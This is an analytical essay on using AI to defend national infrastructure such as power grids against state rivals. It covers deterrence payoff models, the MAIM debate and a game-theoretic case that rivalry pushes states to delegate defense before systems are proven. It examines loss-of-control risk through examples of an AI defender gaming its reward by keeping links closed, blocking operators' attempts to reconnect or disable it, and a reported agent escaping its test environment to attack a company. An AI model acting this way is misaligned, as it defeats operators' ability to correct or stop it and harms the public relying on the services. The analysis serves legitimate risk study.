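# Automating National Defense with AI: Deterring Rivals and the Risk of Losing Control

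## The argument and the terms it uses

States increasingly use artificial intelligence to protect the services they depend on, such as power grids, ports and military supply, from attack by other states. Strategists have long argued that a country that can withstand an attack is less likely to suffer one. By that reasoning, AI that strengthens a country's defenses also helps prevent attacks. AI safety researchers study the danger that people will lose the ability to direct or stop the AI systems they use. Both concerns apply when the defense itself runs on AI. To repel a fast attack, a system needs broad access and freedom to act, which also make it harder to stop when it does something nobody wanted.

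A hypothetical power company operates in a country with a hostile rival. The computers that monitor its substations and open its breakers, called operational technology, exchange data with the company's offices, equipment vendors and neighbouring utilities, and an intruder can enter through any of those connections. The rival attacks with AI agents that move between machines faster than the night shift can read its alarms. In response, the government lets an AI system watch the traffic and cut data links at any hour without asking for approval. The system cuts off the computer network around an infected substation but leaves the power lines in service.

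The case is invented, but most of its parts exist. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with international partners, asks operators to be able to disconnect vital systems from all other networks in a crisis, and sketches a plan for a fictitious transmission company. The company first ends remote workers' access to its operational technology, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between office and operational networks, then lower-priority links to other operational networks. Finally, it isolates its vital systems completely. The company sets the trigger for each step in advance. Isolation forces staff to use manual processes and stops the company from exchanging data with other utilities and with the operators who schedule power, so a wrong decision to isolate also does harm.

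Speed is the reason to hand that decision to a machine. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned on 30 November 2026 that attackers were using software built on large language models to automate stages of their operations. The agency saw greater speed and scale but no new techniques. In the same article, John Harmon of Elastic, a firm that sells security software, cited company research in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Elastic has a commercial interest in that figure, but even sixteen minutes would leave little time for a chain of phone calls. CISA advised naming in advance the people who may contain an attack. Harmon wanted AI to help with the response while people kept the critical decisions. The government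 in the example goes further than both by handing the decision to a machine.

### Deterrence, resilience and delegation

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. A rival that wants to cause a blackout, for example, may not bother to send its agents if it expects the grid to shut them out within seconds. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. The same rival may hold back because it fears a counterattack on its own grid. Both terms go back to 1960, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), and the original definition of denial was already based on the capability to deny the other side any gains. The Atlantic Council (2021) quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who says that denial "requires convincing an opponent that he will not attain his goals on the battlefield."

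Resilience is the ability of a state's systems to resist an attack, keep working through it and recover. For example, a resilient power grid blocks most intrusions, keeps supplying hospitals during the ones that succeed and restores full service by morning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, gives a similar definition but adds adaptation to future shocks. The measures it lists against AI-enabled cyberattacks include automated shutdown that isolates infected systems while backup infrastructure keeps running. The imagined grid defense is thus a fairly ordinary resilience measure, and it becomes deterrence by denial only if it changes what the rival expects an attack to achieve.

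Even a purely defensive measure can alarm a rival. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and provoke a response. For example, if one state has an AI that can find intruders on its grid, a rival may speed up its own program because it suspects that the AI could also break into another grid.

Delegation means letting an AI system take decisions or actions that people took before, for instance when software rather than the shift supervisor picks which links to cut. Standing authority is permission for an AI system to act without human approval of each action, so that the supervisor may learn which links it cut overnight only the next morning. Much of the AI on the power grid involves neither. AZoM's *PNNL Launches AI Initiative to Strengthen National Power Grid Security* describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National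 Laboratory, a US government laboratory, want AI to help operators work out where to send electricity and which parts of the grid to isolate. The operators still make those decisions. The US Energy Department's laboratories also use AI to model the grid, which does not in itself give the AI authority over it. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) quotes an official who says that, in demonstrations, this modelling was 4,000 times faster than most utilities can manage.

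An AI system's access is what it can reach (networks, data, machines), and its permissions are what it may do there. The grid defender might have access to every firewall in the company and permission to close connections, but no permission to operate the breakers. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* reports that CISA and its partners advise organizations to begin with low-risk uses and not to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. A grid defender with standing authority is hard to reconcile with both pieces of advice.

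Manual fallback is the ability to run a service safely without the AI system that normally runs it, for example by having crews who can operate substations by hand and by telephone. A common-mode failure is the failure of several systems at once because they share a component, such as an AI model. For example, if three utilities buy the same AI product, it could make the same mistake at all three on the same night.

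### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy the systems where they have, or can gain, the opportunity to do harm.

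The last condition concerns the deployment environment, the authors' term for how a system is used and its technical and institutional setting. Three features of it affect the risk. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, which in the authors' examples include energy grids. Access covers the channels through which the AI can affect the world, such as internet connections and cloud computing. Permissions are its authorizations to take particular actions, such as executing code. A customer service chatbot has little of any of these, while a grid defender that can act at machine speed has a lot of all three by design. A government chooses the deployment environment, whereas capabilities and propensities depend largely on the developer.

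The propensity could come from misalignment. A misaligned system has objectives that differ from those its operators intended. For example, a grid defender rewarded for reducing hostile connections might keep links closed permanently, since a closed link carries no hostile traffic. In that case the operators rewarded a poor proxy for what they wanted. Misalignment can also arise when a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Similarly, a grid defender whose training exercises always featured intruders on vendor accounts could learn to act against vendor accounts and ignore intruders elsewhere.

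Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required for loss of control. Their assessment came before the summer, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

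They also disagree about what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared definitions from research, law and industry and found no consensus, even on whether lost control has to be hard to regain. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would include one that wrongly severs a single link. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and achieving goals. On that account, people can lose varying degrees of control to AI that is far from superhuman, and this has long been possible. The claim that automated defense carries some loss-of-control risk is almost trivially true under definitions this wide, but worth arguing about under the narrower one.

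Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. Deviations are easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction. If operators could regain control of a national grid only by shutting it down for weeks, that would be a bounded loss of control. The argument about national defense doesn't depend on the possibility of extinction.

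Several other failures look similar from the control room. What separates them is who, if anyone, can still direct the system.

| Event | Example on the grid | Who can direct the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary malfunction | The AI mistakes a maintenance session for an attack and cuts off a substation; staff override it and reconnect | The operators |
| Misuse by a person | An engineer orders the AI to cut off a city's substations in order to extort money | The engineer |
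| Capture by an enemy | The rival steals administrator credentials and gives the AI its orders | The rival |
| Loss of control | The AI treats attempts to reconnect or disable it as intrusions and blocks them, and the grid can't run without it | Nobody, or nobody at a bearable cost |

Loss of control can be hard to separate from malfunction, misuse and capture. Stix and colleagues point out that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even without misalignment, if the system already had enough access and permissions. Misuse could also become loss of control if a person instructed an AI to escape control and then couldn't recall it either. Capture causes the most confusion, because US defense documents use "loss of control" for an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon. The difference matters for strategy because a government can threaten or bargain with a rival that has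 seized the AI defending its power grid, but has no one to threaten or bargain with if nobody controls the system.

In active loss of control, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, which is slower, people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems, and come to rely on them too much to take the decisions back. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active kind, as does *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which leaves out systems that are merely unpredictable. In the argument about national defense, passive dependence creates the conditions for active misbehavior.

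### The argument in four premises

1. A defense that withstands a rival's AI lowers what the rival can expect to gain by attacking, and so deters the attack.
2. Rivalry pushes states to delegate that defense to AI systems before anyone has shown the systems to be reliable.
3. Effective delegation requires wide access and authority, and becomes costly to withdraw.
4. AI systems in that position may act outside human intent.

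Therefore some resilience against states creates loss-of-control risk.

The claim about access and authority applies even when an AI has only the permissions its task requires. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists hazardous states for an AI deployment, including permissions that exceed the assigned task, operations too fast for people to oversee, and dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. Operators can in principle fix excess permissions by limiting them to the task, but stopping an AI attack anywhere on a national grid would still require very wide permissions. The claim about withdrawal concerns what happens later, once staff and procedures have adjusted to the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect militaries to reach a point where removing AI would itself endanger the nation.

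The conclusion fails outright only if one of the last three premises is false for every kind of defense that states automate. States might wait until testing had shown a system to be reliable, and the tests might be good enough to trust. Narrow permissions might be enough for an effective defense, which would limit the damage a system could do if it erred. Withdrawal might stay easy because operators kept a working manual fallback, so they would switch the system off and treat the episode as a malfunction. Or the systems might do what their operators intend. That would remove active loss of control but not passive loss, since a government can become unable to take back decisions from a system that has always worked as intended.

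The risk of losing control would remain even if strong defenses deterred no one, because believing that they deter is enough for governments to build them. But the trade-off would look much worse, since the state would accept a new danger and get less safety from its rival in return.

The argument doesn't require its premises to be certain. To illustrate with invented numbers, there might be a 50% chance that a state delegates its grid defense too early, a 40% chance that it then can't withdraw the system without unacceptable consequences, and a 5% chance that a system in that position acts outside human intent in a way its operators can't contain. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of losing control. Halving any one of them halves that risk, and bringing any one close to zero nearly eliminates it. All three must describe the same deployment, because a risky system in one agency and an irreplaceable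 one in another don't together create this danger.

The conclusion is also limited to "some" resilience. One kind of automated defense that fits the premises would be enough to establish it. The conclusion does not apply to measures that give an AI system nothing to control, such as the printed copy of the isolation plan that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wants operators to keep offline. It also does not show whether a measure increases risk overall. A hardened grid should better withstand an AI system that has escaped someone else's control, so a measure can add one loss-of-control risk while reducing another.

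## How a strong defense against AI attack could deter a rival

A government that is considering an attack weighs what it could gain against what it could lose. Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds, V the value of success to the attacker, and C the expected cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The attack is worth making only if

pV > C

Suppose a long blackout in an enemy's capital would be worth 100 to an attacker, and the drawbacks of trying to cause one amount to 20. With a 0.5 chance of success, the attempt brings an average benefit of 50, for a net gain of 30. If the defender cuts that chance to 0.15, the average benefit falls to 15, so the attacker expects to lose 5 and does better not to attack. The table compares these two cases with three others, all using invented numbers.

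| Situation | p | V | C | Expected gain (pV − C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak defense | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Defender blocks most intrusions | 0.15 | 100 | 20 | −5 |
| Defender restores power quickly | 0.5 | 35 | 20 | −2.5 |
| Defender credibly threatens retaliation | 0.5 | 100 | 55 | −5 |
| Defender blocks most intrusions, but AI makes attacking cheap | 0.15 | 100 | 5 | 10 |

An attack is worthwhile to a rival when pV exceeds C, where p is the chance that it succeeds, V is the value of success to the attacker, and C is the attacker's expected cost. Resilience lowers p by blocking intrusions and V by speeding recovery, because a short blackout is worth less to an enemy than a long one. The threat of punishment raises C if the attacker believes the victim would identify it and retaliate. These measures deter an attack only if they bring pV below C. If V is 100 and C is 20, the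 attack breaks even at p = 0.2, so cutting p from 0.5 to 0.25 would halve the expected damage but not deter the attacker. Cutting p to 0.15 would deter it, but the attack would become worthwhile again if AI reduced C to 5.

*The new cyber deterrent isn't a weapon, it's cyber recovery* (2026), an opinion piece from Federal News Network, argues for lowering V. It says an attack loses its strategic value if the enemy knows that the US military can recover its data immediately. The piece also dismisses punishment on the ground that AI agents don't fear it. Even if that is true, the government that decides whether to launch them can fear punishment. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues instead that defense and resilience are not enough for cyber deterrence. Under the payoff condition, a state can combine the two approaches by lowering p and V and raising C at the same time.

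Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces the general idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 about how the balance between attack and defense affects the likelihood of conflict. If a technology helps defenders more than attackers, both sides have less incentive to attack. But Lohn also takes 48 propositions about cyber conflict from a later paper by Jervis and two co-authors, and one of them is that defensive success does not discourage attackers. That would be true wherever attacking takes little enough money and effort. If success is worth 100 times what an intrusion takes, and nobody retaliates, the defender has to push the attacker's chance of success below 1% to deter it. Denial is therefore more promising against a blackout, which takes long preparation and risks a war, than against routine spying.

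### Sabotage or resilience

The best-known strategy for deterrence between AI powers relies on sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to fear any rival that gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger them too. So the others would disable the project first, by covertly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by destroying data centers. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MAIM resembles denial because a state holds back when it expects its own project to fail. But MAIM depends on the threat of attack, whereas a defense such as a resilient power grid doesn't threaten a rival's data centers.

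Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the likelihood of such a standoff in three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur: China comes to expect that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70%), China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60%), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about 25%. The probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and multiplying them is valid only if each one is properly conditioned on the steps before it.

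Michael Mazarr rejects MAIM altogether in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND. He argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's soil without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. A state might also race ahead anyway, hoping to reach superintelligence in time to block the attack. He fears most that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and strike on a misreading. In his view, MAIM relies entirely on striking first, whereas nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which made striking first pointless.

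Several of these objections come from an earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which also argued that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival sabotages, so it might as well try. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replied to the commentary and to other critics before Mazarr wrote his own essay.

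They argue that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs huge, hot data centers that are hard to put underground, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A saboteur could start with a cyberattack and escalate only if the rival continued. They accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but argue that the race to superintelligence would create those dangers with or without MAIM. They propose fully autonomous AI research and development as the threshold, which they expect to take months to years to produce superintelligence, though they add that deterrence can work without a precise line. They answer the argument that a state might as well try by saying that it would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. They consider the comparison with nuclear retaliation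 irrelevant, since MAIM disables a dangerous project and does not depend on avenging an attack.

The reply on feasibility is fairly good. Spoiling one training run takes much less effort than destroying hundreds of targets, although holding back a whole country's AI for years might not. The reply on intelligence is weaker. Even if the race is the reason states can't see each other's progress clearly, a policy of striking at the right moment depends on knowing that progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires both visibility and the ability to sabotage, and that states could increase both. Hendrycks and Khoja want verification for the same reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any such regime temporary.

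Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- Restraint and reassurance: the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- Awareness: the United States learns as much as it can about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and watches for signs of misuse or loss of control.
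- Staying level: the United States keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
- Resilience: the country protects its AI industry from a first strike and prepares the rest of society to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents.

He emphasizes resilience most. He also wants to preserve the ability to retaliate in many different ways, so his strategy raises C as well as lowering p and V. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the US AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it.

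Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden data centers, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because their strategy depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney concludes that a government that wants MAIM to work should stop short of the strictest level of cybersecurity for AI projects and build its data centers away from other critical infrastructure. Protecting hospitals, ports and water supplies is compatible with either strategy.

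Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja most about how fast AI will advance. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no state can gain total dominance at a single moment. If that's right, a state that can absorb a series of separate shocks has little reason to start a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one, in which case a better-defended power grid would do little to reassure the state that is behind. They also doubt that any state would trust a rival's promises. Mazarr concedes that promises alone won't be enough, and that a sudden threshold would change his calmer assessment. His case for resilience is stronger than his forecast, though, because the attacks and accidents he wants to prepare for could occur whether AI advances gradually or quickly.

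### Whether AI favors the attacker

Resilience can deter only if defenders can lower p or V enough against attackers who also have AI. That depends partly on the offense-defense balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders.

Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. For example, if each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that AI agents make repeated attempts affordable by running many in parallel. The organizations most at risk are those that spent little on security because attackers had never found them worth the trouble. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI makes these organizations worth attacking by changing the economics of each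 additional attack. A small power company that connects to a large one could be among them.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) says AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but describes three ways the advantage could move to attackers. One is that the most capable AI is expensive to run for long periods, so a defender may be unable to afford it across an entire network, while an attacker can concentrate it on one part.

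AI might also come to carry out every stage of an attack without people. Russia's cyberattacks played a modest role in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Withers attributes this partly to the months of preparation that sophisticated attacks require. Such long preparation makes it hard to time a blackout to an invasion whose date hasn't been set. An AI that could break in at short notice could cause a blackout just as troops crossed the border, when it would be most valuable to the attacker. This would raise V as well as p in the payoff condition.

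Unreliability remains a problem, and it hurts defenders more than attackers. An attacker can tolerate an agent that fails nine times in ten, but a defender whose AI fails that often will cause its own outages. Attackers could also trick a system that quarantines parts of a network into locking out the defenders, and the automated defense would then raise p.

For defenders, AI can watch a whole network at once and respond as fast as an automated attack moves. Defenders can also pool what they learn, as Withers notes, whereas attackers have to work in secret. And defenders know, or can learn, how their own systems work. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* adds that AI models tend to improve with more data, so large organizations and security companies that collect data from many clients should gain the most.

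Making hacking easier does not make the whole attack easier in proportion. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that an attack has many steps, and that the slowest ones limit how many attacks can succeed. Even if AI could find a flaw in a grid's software with almost no effort, an attacker who needed six months to learn how the substations work would still take at least six months to carry out the attack.

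*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents both attacked and defended. In these contests, teams run identical systems, and each team tries to break into its opponents' systems while repairing its own and keeping them available. The researchers found no significant advantage for attack or defense when a defense counted as successful only if the repair left the service running, or when the defender also had to keep the attacker out. This is useful evidence against the view that AI inherently favors attackers, but failing to find a difference doesn't establish that none exists. The contests also left out the old equipment and slow approvals of a real power company.

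Withers concluded in September 2025 that the outcome was "not predetermined" and depended on choices about research and deployment. He wrote more about how attackers could gain because the consequences would be worse, though he said the evidence for this was not necessarily stronger. He still considered an AI that could carry out a whole cyberattack alone speculative. That judgment looks dated after the OpenAI agent's attack on another company the following summer.

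Later assessments are more pessimistic about the next few years. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to benefit first, because AI can speed up finding flaws and deceiving staff more easily than checking alerts, coordinating teams and repairing live systems. In the long run, it says, defenders may have a structural advantage, because they could use AI to check and repair their systems continuously with a view of the network that attackers would struggle to match. Aspen Digital reports that in June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards to act within months rather than years.

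Lohn doubts that the question has a single answer. He reviewed nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, and expects AI to strengthen some and weaken others. Deterrence depends on the balance at the targets a rival would most like to hit, when the attacker is a government with money and patience. Near-term denial therefore looks doubtful if it relies on keeping such an attacker out. Limiting what the attacker gains by getting in looks more promising, because p can then stay high without making the attack worthwhile. For example, a rival would achieve very little if its attack succeeded but blacked out only one district for an afternoon.

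### A rival that misreads the defense

Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of p. If the true chance of success is 0.15 but the rival believes it is 0.5, the rival attacks, expecting to gain 30. Governments keep many of their defenses secret because describing how a network detects intruders would help intruders avoid detection. A secret defense can limit the damage of an attack, but it can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it.

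Defenders can partly get around this by showing results without revealing their methods. A government can let foreign observers watch a city run for a day without its control network, or publish how long its utilities took to restore service in an exercise, without revealing how to break in. Recovery is easier to show publicly than detection, which is another reason to prefer lowering V. A rival can also learn how strong the defense is from its own failed attacks, but by then deterrence has already failed at least once.

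It is hard to tell from the record whether any of this works. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, which they attribute to deterrence by threats that were never very precise. But Withers reports that US intelligence has confirmed extensive Chinese intrusions into American critical infrastructure, which officials believe are preparations for a major crisis or conflict. China may therefore have held back because it sees little value in an American blackout in peacetime. If so, that value (V) would jump in a war, and years without such an attack would be weak evidence that the defense could deter one then.

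A defense that the rival can see raises the opposite worry, because it may look like preparation for a first strike. A state that can withstand retaliation has less to fear from attacking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state values a successful attack on its rival at 50 and has a 0.3 chance of success. Its expected gain is 15, so it won't attack while its expected losses, from retaliation and otherwise, are 20. If new defenses reduce those losses to 10, it expects to gain more than it loses by attacking. Because the rival can do the same arithmetic, a purely defensive measure can start a security dilemma.

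The tools can make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software for finding vulnerabilities may help attackers exploit them as well as help defenders repair them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders should build attacking agents to predict which flaws a real enemy would use. A rival that discovered such agents could not easily tell whether they were meant for attack or defense.

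Mazarr proposes combining resilience with promises of restraint and some openness, while leaving both sides able to retaliate. The promises may not persuade anyone, but the choice of defenses can help reassure a rival. Spare transformers and crews who can run a substation by hand are no use for breaking into another country's grid, though they do make retaliation easier to bear. Withers warns that a state is often most vulnerable while switching to a new system, so a rival may be tempted to strike before the switch is complete, and the state itself may feel pressure to act first. Announcing an impenetrable grid two years before it exists could therefore provoke an attack.

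Finally, a rival may attack by mistake, and lowering p or V won't deter an attack that nobody decided to make. The payoff condition describes a government that estimates its chances correctly and controls its own weapons, but real governments often do neither. Withers cites NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, which spread around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage. An AI agent that picks its own targets could hit unintended ones in the same way. Leaders can also mistake a spying operation for the start of an attack.

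Denial still has an advantage over punishment here, because a resilient grid limits the harm from an attack whether it is accidental or deliberate. If the power stays on, leaders have time to find out what happened before they respond, and can avoid adding to the harm by retaliating for an accident. The advantage is smaller if the defense also strikes back automatically, because Withers expects that exchanges between such systems could move too fast for people to calm them. But he also warns that a state without automated defenses could suffer irreversible harm while its diplomats were still talking.

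### Resilience that needs no AI

Much of the resilience that could deter an attack requires only ordinary equipment and well-trained staff, not AI. Mazarr's list includes protecting infrastructure, training the population, planning for disaster recovery and preparing to keep services running in a degraded state. Many successful attacks also exploit basic weaknesses. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes one in which attackers entered through a remote access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. A senator said that "cybersecurity 101" would have stopped it.

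Defenders need AI more when they have to find and stop an intruder quickly. The National Academies warn that without AI-enabled defenses, critical infrastructure would face autonomous attacks on a scale that people could not handle. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every organization to have AI that watches for attacks and repairs weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The Federal News Network piece also recommends AI-powered backup for recovery, but offline copies of data, spare parts and practiced crews already take away much of what an attacker could gain. A state can therefore lower V considerably without AI, and needs AI mainly to lower p against attackers that move faster than its staff.

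## Why rivalry pushes states to hand defense to AI systems

A government that needs AI to defend against fast attackers could still test a system for years before letting it act without approval. The argument's second premise is that rivalry will shorten this testing. No authority above states protects them, so, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, they build up their own strength even when none wants to dominate.

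One state's precautions can worry its neighbors. Jervis's 1978 article is the classic account of this security dilemma. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre (2021) discusses it alongside the political scientist Charles Glaser's question of why a state should mind making its rival less secure. A nervous rival may be easier to deter, but if it responds, both states may end up worse off than before. For example, Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained a significant advantage.

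With AI, Scharre worries that states will respond to their rivals by automating more. He quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors let machines decide and the machines turned out to be faster, "even if they're bad" at deciding.

Whether an AI defends better than people depends on the task. In an invented example, a power grid's sensors raise 100 alarms in a night, and 10 are real attacks. An AI that judges nine alarms in ten correctly stops 9 attacks and cuts 9 data links for no reason. A human team that never makes a mistake but needs twenty minutes stops none if the attackers finish in eight. The AI is the better defender despite its worse judgment, as long as the links are easy to reconnect. If each mistaken cut were a missile launch instead, the same error rate would be intolerable. Militaries already automate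 the close defense of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets because people are too slow. Scharre fears that competition will spread this automation to much wider areas of war.

### A game between two states

States A and B each either restrain, by keeping human approval for defensive actions, or delegate those actions to AI. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one delegates, it gets 3.5 because its defenses react faster, and the other gets 1 because its rival now has less to fear from retaliation. If both delegate, each gets 2 because neither has an advantage and both have given up some control over a crisis.

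A state that delegates also risks its AI acting outside human control. Let x be the expected loss from one state's AI doing so, which is the probability that it happens multiplied by the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so in this game each state that delegates imposes an expected loss of x on both itself and its rival. All these payoffs are invented for illustration.

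| | B restrains | B delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1 − x, B: 3.5 − x |
| A delegates | A: 3.5 − x, B: 1 − x | A: 2 − 2x, B: 2 − 2x |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 3.5 − x by delegating, so A should delegate only if x is below 0.5. If B delegates, A gets 1 − x by restraining and 2 − 2x by delegating, so A should delegate if x is below 1. B faces the same choice.

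When x is below 0.5, each state therefore does better by delegating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When x is above 1, each does better by showing restraint, whatever the other does. Between 0.5 and 1, each does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

| x | Both restrain | State that delegates alone | State that restrains alone | Both delegate | Best choice |
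| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Delegate |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Do what the rival does |
| 1.2 | 3 | 2.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | Restrain |

At x = 0.7, mutual restraint is worth five times as much to each state as mutual delegation, and neither would gain by abandoning it alone. But if q is the probability A assigns to B restraining, A should restrain only if q is above 2(1 − x), which is 60% here. This threshold drops to 20% at x = 0.9 and rises to 90% at x = 0.55. At x = 0.7, two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can therefore both delegate because each sees only a 50% chance that the other will restrain.

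A state can't easily be confident that a rival's defenses wait for human approval. Scharre points out that AI systems are harder to count than ships or missiles. The requirement for approval may also depend on a software setting that a government can change overnight, so even a full inspection could be out of date the next day. Agreements between rivals would have to address these difficulties.

The thresholds also depend on what each government believes about x. If the true value is 1.2 but both governments think it is 0.3, both will delegate and end up with −0.4 instead of 3. This mistake is easy to make with an untested system, because nobody has good evidence about how dangerous it is.

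Even a government that knows x will delegate too readily if it counts only its own share of the loss. At x = 0.4, delegating alone raises A's payoff from 3 to 3.1. But A's AI also imposes an expected loss of 0.4 on B, on top of the 2 that B loses by falling behind. If A counted the danger to both countries, it would weigh its gain before subtracting x, which is 0.5, against 2x, and would delegate alone only if x were below 0.25. An AI that endangered ten countries equally would do ten times as much expected damage as its owner took into account.

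How much of the loss falls on other countries depends on the kind of failure. If an AI system defending a power grid locks out its own operators, it mostly hurts the country that installed it, so that government has good reason to be careful. A system that pursues intruders into foreign networks and can't be recalled is closer to the situation the game describes. But fear of the rival's AI gives a government no reason to restrain its own, because if B has delegated, A bears the danger from B's system whatever A does.

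### Testing and deadlines

The game leaves out the option of testing a system before delegating to it. Suppose the payoffs repeat every year for five years, B has already delegated, and each state's AI has an x of 0.7. A year of testing would reduce x for A's system to 0.3. If A delegates at once, it gets 0.6 a year, or 3 in total. If it tests first, it gets 0.3 in the first year and 1 in each of the next four, or 4.3 in total, so testing is worth the delay even though B has already delegated.

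This matters because the premise is that states will delegate *before* anyone has shown the systems to be reliable. A rival's lead is enough to make a state want automated defenses, but in this example it isn't enough to make the state skip the tests. The state would skip them only if it faced a deadline. For example, if A expected a war in the first year, so that the first year counted more than about five times as much as each later one, A would do better to delegate immediately.

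Two American exercises in 2026 assumed a deadline about a year away. One was a US Army wargame in May, set during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific that had turned into a cyber war against American military networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). Executives from 14 technology companies took part, along with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. The simulated enemy used AI to launch waves of attacks that adapted to the Army's defenses, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up.

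After the exercise, the Army began considering more autonomy for AI agents, especially in wartime. It is considering a "risk continuum" policy that would set out when to loosen human control. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether human involvement should depend on the situation, since the Army might have "a different risk appetite" under heavy attack than in peacetime. Under that approach, an AI system's standing authority would grow as an attack got worse.

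This exercise is the most direct evidence here that fear of an enemy pushes a military towards delegating defense to AI, though it doesn't show a decision to do so. The organizers set the speed of the attacks in the scenario, so the exercise couldn't test whether real attacks would be too fast for human defenders. Technology companies also stand to gain if the Army concludes that it needs more AI agents.

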